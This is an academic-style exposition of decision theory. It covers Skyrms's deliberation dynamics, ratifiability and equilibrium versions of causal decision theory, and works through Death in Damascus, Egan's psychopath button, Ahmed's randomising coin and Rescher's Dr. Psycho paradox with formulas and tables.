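Ratifiability tests where deliberation might end but doesn't describe how a chooser gets there. Skyrms modelled that process in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation*. At each moment, the chooser compares the value of each act with the status quo, which is the average value of all the acts, weighted by the chooser's current credence in performing each one. Skyrms requires only that the rule for changing these credences "seek the good", which means that it raises the credence only of acts that look better than the status quo, and raises the total credence in those acts.

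Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, gives the formula for one such rule, known as Nash dynamics. Taken one step at a time, it amounts to

new t = (k × t + A's gain) / (k + A's gain + B's gain)

An act's gain is the amount by which its value exceeds the status quo, or zero if it does not. A larger constant k makes each step smaller. In the Nice Demon problem with t = 0.5, the status quo is 0.75 and B's gain is 0.25. If k = 1, the leaning towards A falls to 0.40, then to 0.31, and continues towards zero.

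Unlike a list of ratifiable acts, this way of modelling the process shows which fixed point a given chooser will reach and which fixed points are stable. After a small change in the chooser's leaning, deliberation returns to a stable fixed point but not to an unstable one.

### Versions of CDT that require equilibrium

CDT as usually stated allows someone to decide on an act, update on that decision and immediately prefer a different one. Arntzenius (2008), in *No Regrets*, considers this a defect. He proposes "deliberational" CDT, which requires a rational person's credences in their own acts to be at a fixed point when deliberation ends.

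The fixed point may be mixed, leaving the person with some credence in each of several acts. Arntzenius treats a mixed decision as nothing more than this set of credences. He admits that this is odd, because he is then evaluating people's credences about their acts instead of the acts themselves. He does not mean that they should use a randomising device to choose, since people seldom have one available and it would add new options to the problem.

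Allowing mixed leanings guarantees that a fixed point exists. For two acts, a square graph can show this, with the old leaning along the bottom, the leaning after one round of deliberation up the side, and a diagonal where the two are equal. The new leaning cannot be below 0 at the left edge or above 1 at the right edge, so a curve without jumps starts on or above the diagonal, ends on or below it, and must meet it somewhere. For larger numbers of acts, Arntzenius appeals to Brouwer's fixed point theorem, which states that any continuous map from a finite-dimensional, convex, closed and bounded space to itself leaves at least one point unchanged. The possible credences over a finite list of acts and states form such a space.

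The proof fails if the curve has jumps. A chooser who became certain of whichever act currently looked better could switch back and forth forever. A predictor could also introduce a jump by paying only people who end up undecided, so that anyone whose credence reached 0 or 1 would get nothing. Arntzenius dismisses this predictor, arguing that the laws of physics are plausibly continuous, so nothing could respond so abruptly to a person's credences.

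James Joyce derives equilibrium from a rule about evidence, whereas Arntzenius treats being in equilibrium as part of being rational. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt 2019) explains that Joyce's rule requires people to use all the freely available relevant information before they choose. In an unstable problem, each round of deliberation gives the chooser more of this information about the forecast, until they reach equilibrium. Any acts still in contention are then equally good, and Joyce allows the chooser to pick any of them.

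Deliberational CDT is also closely connected to game theory. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only their own strategy. Arntzenius reports Skyrms's result that if players start with the same credences, treat each other's acts as uncorrelated and know each other's rules for changing leanings, then the fixed points of their deliberation are exactly the Nash equilibria of the game.

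### A test for two acts

With two acts and a predictor who is equally accurate about both, three numbers determine the fixed points. One is r. Let x be A's advantage over B if the predictor forecast A, and let y be B's advantage over A if the predictor forecast B. The causal value of A minus that of B is then

q × x − (1 − q) × y

A chooser who is certain of A has q = r, and a chooser who is certain of B has q = 1 − r. Substituting these credences gives the conditions for ratifiability:

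- A is ratifiable when x × r ≥ y × (1 − r).
- B is ratifiable when y × r ≥ x × (1 − r).

If x and y have the same sign, the two acts have equal causal value when

q* = y / (x + y)

Solving the formula for q in terms of t gives the leaning at which this happens:

t* = (q* − (1 − r)) / (2r − 1)

If t* lies between 0 and 1, it is a mixed fixed point. If it lies outside that range, no leaning moves q far enough to make the two acts tie, so the same act looks better at every leaning.

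If x and y have opposite signs, one act is better whichever forecast the predictor made, so it dominates and is the only fixed point. This is true in Newcomb's problem, where, if A is one-boxing, x is −K and y is K, with K being the $1,000 in the other box. The million doesn't affect x or y because, for a given forecast, either both acts yield it or neither does. So only two-boxing is ratifiable, however accurate the predictor is.

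If x and y are both negative and the predictor is accurate enough, neither act is ratifiable, because expecting to take either one makes the other look better. Such a problem is self-defeating. In one example, Skyrms's "Mean Demon" fines people for doing what it predicted. Act A costs 50 if the demon predicted A, act B costs 100 if it predicted B, and a wrong prediction costs nothing. The best-known self-defeating problem is Death in Damascus, in which a man tries to avoid Death, who has predicted which city he will be in.

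If x and y are both positive and the predictor is accurate enough, both acts are ratifiable. The problem is then self-reinforcing, because expecting to take an act makes that act look better. The Nice Demon's problem is an example.

The fixed points for the three problems at r = 0.9 are:

| Problem | x | y | Pure fixed points | Mixed fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | −1,000 | 1,000 | Both boxes | None |
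| Mean Demon | −50 | −100 | None | t* = 0.71, stable |
| Nice Demon | 1 | 2 | A and B | t* = 0.71, unstable |

In both demons' problems, y is twice x, so q* is two-thirds and the mixed fixed point is the same. With a perfect predictor, t* would also be two-thirds, the figure Skyrms gives for the Mean Demon.

"Accurate enough" means that r is greater than both q* and 1 − q*, so for these demons it must be greater than two-thirds. Suppose r = 0.6. In the Nice Demon's problem, even a chooser who was certain of taking A would have q = 0.6, making A worth 0.6 and B worth 0.8, so B would be the only fixed point. In the Mean Demon's problem, A would be the only fixed point, because its smaller fine would outweigh the slightly higher chance of incurring it. A weak predictor can therefore give either problem a single settled answer. When x and y are equal, any accuracy above one half prevents this.

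The square graph shows how deliberation proceeds in each problem. In Newcomb's problem, the curve lies below the diagonal everywhere except the bottom left corner, where the two meet and the chooser is certain of taking both boxes. The chooser's leaning towards one-boxing falls to zero from any starting point.

The Mean Demon's curve starts above the diagonal, crosses it once at 0.71 and finishes below it. A leaning below 0.71 rises and one above it falls, so small steps bring the chooser to the crossing, but large steps may not. Under Nash dynamics with k = 100, a chooser who starts at 0.5 moves to 0.56 and then to 0.59. With k = 1, the same chooser jumps to 0.96 and then back to 0.03. Armendt notes that continuous adjustment is certain to converge in two-act problems of this type, while adjustment in steps may need some damping.

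The Nice Demon's curve meets the diagonal at both corners and at 0.71. It lies below the diagonal to the left of 0.71 and above it to the right. A chooser at exactly 0.71 has no reason to change their inclination, but any extra inclination towards either act grows until they are certain they will choose it.

### Whether CDT needs an equilibrium

Armendt argues that CDT needs no such requirement. His "unadorned" version endorses, at each moment, whichever act is best by the chooser's credences at that moment. If the credences change as the chooser deliberates, so does the endorsement, just as a good adviser changes their advice when news comes in. Someone who stops deliberating early, because time is short or thinking takes effort, should do what looks best when they stop.

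Armendt had defended the same view in 1988 with a problem from Ellery Eells and William Harper. In that problem, a very accurate predictor forecasts only whether the chooser will take act C.

| | Forecast: C | Forecast: not C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 2 |

B is the only ratifiable act. A chooser who is sure of choosing A will prefer B, and one who is sure of choosing C will prefer A. CDT recommends B when the chooser's credence that the predictor forecast C is below one-third, C when it is between one-third and one-half, and A when it is above one-half. Eells and Harper thought B was the right answer and that CDT needed an addition to reach it. Armendt replied that someone who currently thinks a forecast of C likely should take A, and that in any case learning from one's own deliberation need not lead to B.

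Suppose the predictor is practically perfect and a chooser is evenly divided between A and C, with no inclination towards B. The chooser's credence in a forecast of C is then one-half, which makes A and C worth 3 each and B only 2.5. This is a stable fixed point, so the chooser could deliberate indefinitely without being drawn to B. Requiring an equilibrium is therefore weaker than requiring a ratifiable act.

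One argument for expecting ratifiable choices comes from self-knowledge. Skyrms considers a person who is about to receive some information, which may be only the result of further thought. She knows she will then choose the act with the highest causal value, and she knows which act that would be for each thing she might learn. Skyrms proves that she must already be sure of choosing an act that is ratifiable now. In Newcomb's problem, she must already be certain she will take both boxes.

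In the Mean Demon's problem, nobody can have that much self-knowledge, because no act is ratifiable. Skyrms therefore calls the assumption powerful, though it looks modest. He adds that a person who sees this may as well take the act with the highest current value and accept the regret. Mixed acts would not always help, since randomising might carry a penalty or the demon might foresee the result.

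Solomon's *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* groups Armendt, Arntzenius and Joyce as champions of a "dynamic deliberation approach", and Armendt sees little practical difference between his view and those of the other two. In a self-defeating problem, the acts tie at equilibrium, so people who recognise the pattern can skip the calculation and "just pick" one. Joyce's rule also applies only while getting information has no downside, so it does not forbid acting early when further thinking has one.

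This agreement depends on the options being tied, and they are not tied at the stable fixed points of a self-reinforcing problem. In the Nice Demon's problem, under unadorned CDT, a chooser with a leaning of 0.8 should take A and a chooser with a leaning of 0.5 should take B. Further deliberation makes each of them more certain. What they should do therefore depends on their initial leaning, unless CDT also includes a way of choosing between equilibria.

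### Spurious equilibria

In the Nice Demon's problem with r = 0.9, a person who has settled on A can expect 0.9, while one who has settled on B can expect 1.8. Choosing A is a spurious equilibrium, meaning a fixed point that yields less in expectation than another fixed point of the same rule in the same problem.

The mixed fixed point is also spurious, although its yield depends on what the demon can foresee. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz (2021) distinguishes a demon who can tell how an undecided person will finally act from one who can detect only the indecision. At t* = 0.71, the average yield is about 1.16 with the first demon and 0.67 with the second, both below 1.8.

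Following the loop does not get a chooser out of a stable spurious equilibrium. Someone who is certain of choosing A thinks the demon probably forecast A, so B is worth only 0.2 to them. Arntzenius therefore adds the condition that an ideally rational person is never in one equilibrium when another has higher utility. Schwarz also favours a "best-equilibrium" version of CDT, and both proposals select B.

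The addition is hard to justify on causal grounds. The figures 0.9 and 1.8 are the evidential values of A and B, since each is calculated from the credences that go with taking that act. When the fixed points are pure, choosing the best one therefore means applying EDT to the ratifiable acts. A causal theorist might ask why a person who is nearly sure that the demon forecast A should take B, given that the choice cannot change the forecast. Arntzenius thinks an ideally rational person is always in the best equilibrium, so he can answer that such a person would never have had those credences. This does not help an ordinary chooser who already leans strongly towards A.

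Two-boxing in the original Newcomb problem is not a spurious equilibrium by this definition. Two-boxers win far less on average than one-boxers, but two-boxing is the only fixed point of CDT, so requiring agents to choose the best equilibrium would not change CDT's advice.

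## When every choice undermines itself

The best-known self-defeating problem, Death in Damascus, comes from Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978), which retells an old tale. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, and Death finds him there the next day. Death explains he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because he knew their appointment was in Aleppo. Versions of the tale go back at least to the ninth century, according to Armendt.

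Gibbard and Harper turn the tale into a decision problem by adding an appointment book. Weeks ago, Death predicted which city the man would be in tomorrow and wrote it in the book. The man dies if he is in that city and survives if he is in the other. His choice cannot change the entry, but he knows Death's predictions are very reliable, so going to either city is strong evidence that Death will be there.

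### A fallible Death

Suppose survival is worth 1 and death 0, and Death's prediction is right with probability r whichever city the man goes to. Let q be the man's credence that the book lists Damascus. The causal value of staying in Damascus is then 1 − q, and that of going to Aleppo is q.

If the man is certain that he will stay in Damascus, q equals r, so staying is worth 1 − r to him and going to Aleppo is worth r. If he is certain that he will go to Aleppo, the values are reversed. So whenever r is above 1/2, the city he has settled on looks worse than the other, and neither choice is ratifiable. Even with a very poor predictor, at r = 0.51, a man who has settled on Damascus thinks he would have a 49 percent chance of surviving there and a 51 percent chance in Aleppo.

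The only fixed point is where the man leans equally toward both cities, which gives each a causal value of 1/2. This value is the chance that a given city is safe, judged while he has no idea which one he will choose. It differs from his chance of surviving, which is 0.1 wherever he goes if r = 0.9. EDT gives both cities a value of 0.1.

### When travelling has a cost

The two cities need not be equally attractive. Armendt credits Reed Richter with an asymmetric version, published in 1984, and suggests adding a small incentive against travel. Let c be the disutility of travelling to Aleppo, in units where survival is worth 1.

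| | Book says Damascus | Book says Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 1 |
| Go to Aleppo | 1 − c | −c |

A man who is certain of staying values staying at 1 − r and leaving at r − c. Staying is therefore ratifiable when

r ≤ (1 + c)/2

Going to Aleppo is ratifiable only when r ≤ (1 − c)/2, which never happens if Death predicts better than chance. With c = 0.1, lowering r to 0.55 or below lets the man settle on staying, because the chance that Death expects him in Damascus is then too small to make the journey worthwhile.

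At higher accuracies the fixed point is mixed. The two acts tie when 1 − q = q − c, so q must be (1 + c)/2, or 0.55. If r = 0.9, the man has that credence when his leaning towards staying is

t = (0.55 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.5625

or about 56 percent. The test with x and y gives the same answer, with x = −0.9 and y = −1.1. The leaning would be 75 percent at r = 0.6 and 55 percent with a perfect predictor.

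Another possible asymmetry, mentioned by Armendt, is that Death may be better at predicting the man's presence in one city than in the other. Suppose that travel is free and that Death is right with probability 0.9 if the man stays and 0.6 if he leaves. The cities then tie when he leans only 20 percent towards staying. A tie requires him to lean heavily towards Aleppo because going there is weaker evidence of where Death will be.

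In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares object to these mixed fixed points. In their version, Death is a perfect predictor, the man values his life at $1,000, and fleeing costs $1. The fixed point is a leaning of 50.05 percent towards staying, so almost half the people who reach it pay a dollar to travel to a city where they are certain to die. With r = 0.9 and c = 0.1, 44 percent of people at the fixed point would pay to travel without improving their chance of survival. The whole group would average about 0.056, compared with 0.1 for people who always stay. EDT recommends staying at every accuracy, because under EDT the chance of survival is the same in both cities and only fleeing has a cost.

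### The psychopath button

In 2007, the philosopher Andy Egan used problems of this type to argue that CDT is false. In the most discussed one, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but he would much rather live among them than die. He is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Pressing it would not make him a psychopath, since whether he is one is already settled.

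Paul's being a psychopath takes the place of a predictor's forecast that he will press. In *CDT for reflective agents*, Schwarz gives pressing a utility of 10 if Paul is not a psychopath and −90 if he is. Doing nothing has a utility of 0. Suppose that 95 percent of people who press are psychopaths and 95 percent of people who refrain are not.

Paul starts out confident that he is not a psychopath. If he puts the chance that he is one at 5 percent, pressing has a causal value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5, so CDT seems to recommend pressing. Under EDT, pressing is worth 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 90 = −85, so Paul should not press. Egan agrees, writing, "It's irrational for Paul to press." *Egan and Agents* reports that philosophers without training in decision theory strongly agreed with Egan in informal polls.

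But Paul's credence that he is a psychopath should rise as he becomes more inclined to press. If q is that credence, pressing has a causal value of 10 − 100q, which is zero when q = 0.1. With a 95 percent link, Paul has that credence when his leaning towards pressing is

t = (0.1 − 0.05)/0.9 = 0.056

or about 5.6 percent. This is the only fixed point. Schwarz's own figure is 10 percent, because he treats the link as perfect.

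Paul has a settled choice if the link is weaker, just as the man in Damascus does if Death is less accurate. Refraining is ratifiable when the link is 90 percent or weaker. At 90 percent, if Paul is certain he will refrain, he still thinks there is a 10 percent chance that he is a psychopath, which is enough to make pressing no better than doing nothing. With a stronger link, being certain he will refrain makes him confident enough that he is not a psychopath for pressing to look better. So CDT rules out pressing when the link is fairly strong, but not when it is very strong.

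### Whether pressing is permissible

Deliberation weakens the original objection but doesn't remove it. At the fixed point, pressing and refraining have the same causal value, so CDT seems to permit pressing. Yet 95 percent of people who press are psychopaths and die. If 5.6 percent of choosers press and the 95 percent rate still holds for them, choosers average about −4.7, while people who always refrain get 0.

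Joyce (2012), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, accepts that pressing is permissible and defends that answer. He works with another of Egan's examples, Murder Lesion, in which someone is deciding whether to shoot a despot. Killing the despot is worth 10, missing is worth −30, and not shooting is worth 0. A fifth of the population has a brain lesion that makes people more willing to shoot but also makes them miss. Eighty percent of people with the lesion shoot, compared with 10 percent of those without it.

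The would-be assassin starts with a 20 percent credence that she has the lesion, which gives shooting a causal value of 2. Joyce compares acting on this figure to playing blackjack without looking at your own face-down card, even though looking has no downside. The assassin has likewise not yet used something she already knows, which is that shooting currently looks better to her. That makes her more likely to shoot and so more likely to have the lesion. Once she has used all such information, her credence in the lesion is 25 percent and the two acts have equal causal value. If the statistical link between shooting and the lesion stays the same throughout, her leaning towards shooting rises from 24 to about 32 percent.

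She knows that she will regret whichever act she chooses, but Joyce denies that this makes both acts irrational. A regret is warranted only if the other act really would have been better. At the fixed point, she thinks there is a 25 percent chance that shooting would lose her 30 and a 75 percent chance that refraining would forgo a gain of 10. The possible regrets balance at 7.5, since 0.25 × 30 = 0.75 × 10. In Paul's case, they balance at 9, since 0.1 × 90 = 0.9 × 10.

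Joyce suspects that the intuition against shooting comes from a bias towards the status quo. He redescribes the case so that the despot is about to murder ten people. The differences between the outcomes stay the same, but refraining now looks like allowing a loss, and he says some people would be uncomfortable about it. A status quo bias is a plausible explanation, but Joyce has no survey to show how much of the intuition it accounts for. His position is hardest to accept when almost no one who shoots would succeed. He insists that shooting remains permissible even if fewer than one shooter in a billion would, and suggests that people who disagree no longer imagine the act as a free choice.

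Armendt's reply doesn't require Paul to reach the fixed point. Egan described CDT as recommending the act that is best given the chooser's initial views about what causes what. Armendt's unadorned CDT uses the chooser's current views instead, so it never recommends an act that the chooser currently expects to be worse. Armendt thinks Egan's intuition comes from taking one step of deliberation and then stopping for no stated reason. With another step, the chooser would notice that refraining is evidence that pressing is safe.

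This answers Egan's charge as he stated it, but it doesn't explain why people who follow CDT to the fixed point would average less than people who simply refrain. The size of that loss depends on how they break the tie. If Paul left the choice to a coin unrelated to psychopathy, his pressing would no longer be evidence that he was a psychopath, and he would average 0 whether he pressed or refrained. He loses on average only if whatever breaks the tie is linked to psychopathy.

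Ahmed raises two other objections to this use of fixed points, and Schwarz answers both. Ahmed asks how someone could be 90 percent confident of refraining while being indifferent between refraining and pressing, unless they had given up control of what they did. Schwarz replies that a donkey between two equally good stacks of hay can settle on one and be confident of eating it while still liking both equally. He also suggests that in unstable problems people may control only how inclined they are to each act, while some process below conscious reasoning makes the final choice.

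Ahmed's other objection adds a second button, B, which does the same thing as the first, A, but costs a small fee. Pressing B is not evidence of psychopathy. The argument has three steps:

1. If the choice is between B and doing nothing, Paul should press B.
2. If he has to press one of the buttons, CDT recommends A, because it saves the fee.
3. A causal theorist must therefore think that pressing A is better than doing nothing.

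Schwarz rejects the last step because the value of A depends on which other options are available. A follower of CDT who must press one of the buttons will expect to press A, conclude that he is a psychopath and value A at −90. If doing nothing is also an option, he will reach the fixed point, where A is worth 0. This answer is consistent, but it means that causal theorists cannot rank two acts without knowing what else the chooser could do.

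Several philosophers think Egan's cases add little to Newcomb's problem. Ahmed's *Smokers and psychos* argues that if CDT is right about Newcomb's problem, it is right about Egan's cases too. *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* also appeals to what causal theorists already accept in Newcomb's problem. Gallow, in *The causal decision theorist's guide to managing the news*, distinguishes the two by the kind of news an act brings. One-boxing brings the news that the chooser's situation is good, which Gallow thinks is no reason to one-box. Pressing the button brings news about whether pressing itself will improve things, and Gallow's revised causal theory takes that into account.

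### A coin that Death cannot foresee

The man in Damascus might try to escape his problem by tossing a coin. William Harper argued in 1986 that letting a fair coin decide between the two cities is ratifiable, although choosing either city outright is not. Paul Weirich had already described a version of the case in which this fails, because Death would know that the man had randomised and would find him wherever he was.

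Ahmed's "Dicing with Death" (2014) lets the man randomise his choice for a fee. A merchant offers to toss a fair coin that will send him to Aleppo or Damascus. Death can predict whether the man will accept the offer but not how the coin will land. Travel is free, and the fee is d, in units of survival.

A man who goes to either city without the coin survives with probability 1 − r. With the coin, he survives with probability 1/2. EDT therefore values the coin at 1/2 − d and each city at 1 − r, and it recommends paying any fee up to

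r − 1/2

At r = 0.9, this is 0.4 times the value of the man's life. If the predictor is no better than chance, the coin is worth nothing.

CDT never recommends the coin. The causal values of Aleppo and Damascus are q and 1 − q, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more, which is better than the coin's 1/2 − d. Lu, in *On Dicing with Death*, works out that the only fixed point is equal credence in going to each city and none in accepting the offer. At that point each city has a causal value of 1/2, still slightly more than the coin. CDT rejects the coin even if the man is certain he will accept the offer. Death would have foreseen this and had to guess a city, so the man would be just as likely to survive if he walked to either city and kept his money.

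In a post also called *Dicing with death*, Schwarz points out that the result depends on whether Death can predict how an undecided man will finally act. He compares four cases, assuming that Death is always right about whatever he can predict. The table gives the average results, counting survival as 1 and assuming that followers of CDT remain undecided between the cities.

| What Death can predict | CDT | EDT |
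|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how indecision ends | 0.5 | 0.5 − d |
| Only the coin | 0.5 | 0 |
| Only how indecision ends | 0 | 0.5 − d |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

CDT does better in the first two cases, though a defender of EDT could reply that remaining undecided should then count as one of the options. EDT does better only in the case Ahmed assumes, where Death can predict how the man's indecision will end but not how the coin will land.

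In that case, Schwarz doubts that CDT recommends indecision at all. An undecided man can be certain that he will die, so remaining undecided is worth 0 to him, even though each city has a causal value of 1/2. Staying, leaving and tossing the coin all look better, but each stops looking best once he settles on it. Schwarz concludes that no decision or state of indecision is a rational equilibrium. The proof that a fixed point exists doesn't apply here, because Schwarz drops the assumption that indecision is worth the average of the acts' values.

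Schwarz finds this outcome awkward but not absurd. Suppose the merchant's fee is the man's arms. EDT may still recommend the coin, but a man who is sure he will toss it can see that going straight to Aleppo would give him the same chance of survival and let him keep his arms. Schwarz thinks people may favour the coin because they assume that some option must be rational and see that going straight to either city is not. He also suggests that CDT could rank the states that are not equilibria by how well the man can expect to do in each. Deciding to toss the coin would then rank first, which is the answer Ahmed wanted.

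### Lu's defence of refusing the coin

Lu defends CDT partly by questioning the fee. If the man can make himself unpredictable by staying undecided, he has no reason to pay for a coin toss. Or he could toss the penny he would have given the merchant. Ahmed's example works only if every free method of randomising is predictable or unavailable.

Lu also asks how Death could predict a choice that the man himself cannot foresee. Statistics about the man's past would be of little help in predicting what he will do after an unprecedented meeting with Death. A simulation of his reasoning would reach the same fixed point as he does, but would not show which city he then picks. Lu concludes that Ahmed's story may not describe a genuine decision problem.

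Neither doubt is decisive. A simulation of the man's whole brain could also reproduce the process that breaks the tie, unless that process is truly random. Levinstein and Soares assume it isn't truly random, so the man's "mental coin" looks random to him but not to Death. The example also doesn't need an uncanny predictor. Neal's sorting predictor uses the choices of similar people in the same problem rather than one person's past. If Death could reach r = 0.6 that way, EDT would still recommend paying up to a tenth of the value of survival for the coin.

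Even if the example is coherent, Lu would refuse the coin, and explains why by comparing two penalty kicks. In both, the goalkeeper saves 99 percent of penalties, and the kicker has a gadget that randomises the direction of the kick but leaves a small scar. In the first case, the goalkeeper watches the kicker's body for clues before he dives. CDT recommends using the gadget at the last moment, because this deprives the goalkeeper of those clues. In the second case, the goalkeeper predicts the direction when the kicker steps onto the pitch, then closes his eyes. Lu thinks that using the gadget would then only leave a scar, and that people who want to buy Ahmed's coin are imagining the first case.

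That may be true of some people. But in the second case, a kicker without the gadget should expect to score only once in a hundred attempts, and a kicker with it should expect to score half the time. People can think this is a good reason to use the gadget without confusing the two cases. They disagree with Lu about whether an act must influence the prediction for the correlation to matter, which is also the dispute over Newcomb's boxes.

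### The functional verdict

Levinstein and Soares use functional decision theory to conclude that the man should buy the coin. Death's prediction depends on the man's decision procedure, so if that procedure produced "Aleppo", the book would list Aleppo. In their version of Ahmed's problem, the man again values his life at $1,000 and the coin costs $1. Choosing either city without the coin is worth nothing to him, and buying the coin is worth $499. If there is no coin and travel costs $1, he stays in Damascus, because he will die in either city and staying is free.

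They also describe a problem in which the better option is causally dominated. The man can stay in Damascus, travel to Aleppo for free or climb Mount Olympus. Surviving in either city is worth $1,000 and dying there is worth nothing. The climb is expensive, so surviving on Olympus is worth −$1, but anyone who dies there gets to talk to the gods, which makes dying there worth $500 overall. Wherever Death is waiting, both cities have a higher causal value than Olympus, so every standard version of CDT rules out the climb. Yet with a perfect predictor, people who climb get $500 and people who choose either city get nothing. Functional decision theory and EDT both recommend climbing. If Death can err, EDT recommends it only when r is above about two-thirds.

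Levinstein and Soares regard this as a clear counterexample to CDT. A causal theorist can reply that a man who is sure he will climb should expect Death to be on Olympus, in which case going to either city would give him $1,000 instead of $500. The same argument supports taking both of Newcomb's boxes, so it is unlikely to persuade anyone who rejects it there.

In the psychopath button case, functional decision theory's verdict depends on what psychopathy is. Levinstein and Soares suggest that it is a disposition to do things like pressing the button. Paul's decision procedure then determines both whether he presses and whether he is a psychopath, so he should refrain. But psychopathy might instead affect what people do by bypassing their reasoning. Levinstein and Soares treat the brain lesion in Joyce's example that way, and their theory recommends shooting in that case because the decision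 procedure's output isn't connected to the lesion. By the same reasoning, Paul should press the button if his initial credence that he is a psychopath is below 10 percent.

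## When the predictor offers an antidote

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher devised a case in which the victim survives only if the forecast is right, whereas the man in Damascus survives only if Death's forecast is wrong. In Rescher's case, from his book *Paradoxes* (2001), a patient has eaten an apple that Dr. Psycho gave her and may have laced with a poison, Z. He now offers her a pill that is an antidote to Z but kills anyone who has not taken Z. The pill also has minor side effects. Dr. Psycho poisoned the apple if and only if he predicted that she would take the pill.

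Let life be worth 1, death −1, and life with the side effects 1 − e, where e is small.

| | Forecast: take (apple poisoned) | Forecast: decline (apple safe) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the pill | 1 − e | −1 |
| Decline the pill | −1 | 1 |

### Rescher's two calculations

Rescher calculates the value of each act in two ways. One goes by whether the doctor's prediction is correct. If p is the probability that it is, then:

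- Take: p × (1 − e) + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1 − pe
- Decline: p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

Declining is better by pe, whatever p is. The patient is equally likely to survive either way, and only the pill has side effects.

The other calculation goes by the state of the apple. If p is now the probability that the apple is poisoned, then:

- Take: p × (1 − e) + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1 − pe
- Decline: p × (−1) + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − 2p

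Taking the pill is better when p is above 2/(4 − e), which is just over one half. Rescher adds that the apple is more likely than not to be poisoned, by more than a trivial margin, so this calculation favours the pill.

Rescher thinks the two calculations are equally good, so the patient might as well toss a coin. He finds this unsatisfactory and concludes that expected-value analysis "may leave us in the lurch" because the probabilities may not be well defined. He had already used the case in *Predictive incapacity and rational decision* (1995) as an example of how rational people can be unpredictable when equally cogent analyses conflict.

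Tossing a coin would be especially bad for Dr. Psycho's patient. If the doctor can't foresee how it will land, she has a one in two chance of dying. If he is right 90 percent of the time about people who simply choose, she has only a one in ten chance of dying whichever act she chooses. Tossing a coin makes a person harder to predict, which helps the man in Damascus but harms this patient.

### Three premises that conflict

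Clark and Shackel (2006), in *The Dr. Psycho Paradox and Newcomb's Problem*, show that Rescher's assumptions contradict each other. Each of his calculations uses a single p for both acts, which commits him to more than he says. Altogether he relies on three premises:

1. The apple is more likely to be poisoned than not.
2. The doctor is equally likely to be right whether the patient takes the pill or declines it.
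3. The apple is equally likely to be poisoned whether she takes the pill or declines it.

The calculation by correctness depends on premise 2, and the calculation by the state of the apple depends on premise 3, but premises 1, 2 and 3 can't all be true. By premise 2, the doctor has the same probability r of being right whether or not the patient takes the pill. If she takes it, the doctor is right when the apple is poisoned, so the probability of poison is r. If she declines, he is right when the apple is safe, so the probability of poison is 1 − r. By premise 3, these two probabilities are equal, so both are one half. The apple is then as likely to be safe as poisoned, which contradicts premise 1.

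Any two of the premises are consistent. Clark and Shackel give a set of probabilities for each pair:

| Premises | Take, poisoned | Take, safe | Decline, poisoned | Decline, safe | Poisoned overall | Doctor right if she takes | Doctor right if she declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 9/16 | 3/16 | 1/16 | 3/16 | 5/8 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 1 and 3 | 9/16 | 3/16 | 3/16 | 1/16 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
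| 2 and 3 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The choice of which premise to give up determines what kind of doctor this is. Under premises 2 and 3, he is guessing. Clark and Shackel think a patient could reasonably accept both if she knew nothing about his record or the apple, and she should then decline the pill to avoid the side effects. Under premises 1 and 3, he usually poisons apples, but his forecasts are unrelated to what people do, so the patient should take the pill. EDT and CDT agree in both cases because her choice is no evidence about the apple. Only premises 1 and 2 describe a doctor who can distinguish patients who will take the pill from those who will decline it.

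The probabilities are therefore not ill-defined. Clark and Shackel add that when there are finitely many possibilities, as here, one can always define a probability function over them. Rescher's story doesn't determine which function is right.

CDT doesn't revive the paradox either. Clark and Shackel suggest that, for a causal theorist, the two calculations measure different effects of the pill, so they can differ without contradiction. If so, the calculation by correctness measures the pill's effect on whether the apple is poisoned. The pill has no such effect, so the calculation should give the two acts the same value, but it makes declining slightly better, which Clark and Shackel admit is not altogether satisfactory. A simpler answer is that CDT does not allow "right" and "wrong" as states, just as in Newcomb's problem, which leaves only the calculation by the state of the apple.

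### Where the 5/8 comes from

EDT and CDT disagree when premises 1 and 2 hold. Let e = 0.1. EDT uses the doctor's accuracy of 3/4:

- Take: 0.75 × 0.9 − 0.25 = 0.425
- Decline: 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5

CDT uses the patient's present credence of 5/8 that the apple is poisoned:

- Take: 0.625 × 0.9 − 0.375 = 0.1875
- Decline: 0.375 − 0.625 = −0.25

EDT narrowly favours declining, and CDT favours the pill by a wide margin. Clark and Shackel side with CDT where the two rules disagree. In *Paradoxes from A to Z* (2012), Clark retells the story, adding that the doctor is a good predictor, and concludes that the patient should take the pill if the probability that the apple is poisoned is more than slightly above one half.

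But the 5/8 depends on what the patient expects to do. In Clark and Shackel's table, the probability that she takes the pill is 9/16 + 3/16 = 3/4. Putting this leaning into the formula for q, her credence that the doctor forecast "take", gives

q = 3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 5/8

A patient who trusts the doctor's accuracy and thinks the apple is 5/8 likely to be poisoned must already be 75 percent sure that she will take the pill. If she were 75 percent sure that she would decline, q would be 3/8. Under CDT, taking the pill would then be worth about −0.29 and declining 0.25, so declining would be the rational choice. Hare and Hedden (2015), in *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*, discuss theories with this kind of decision dependence.

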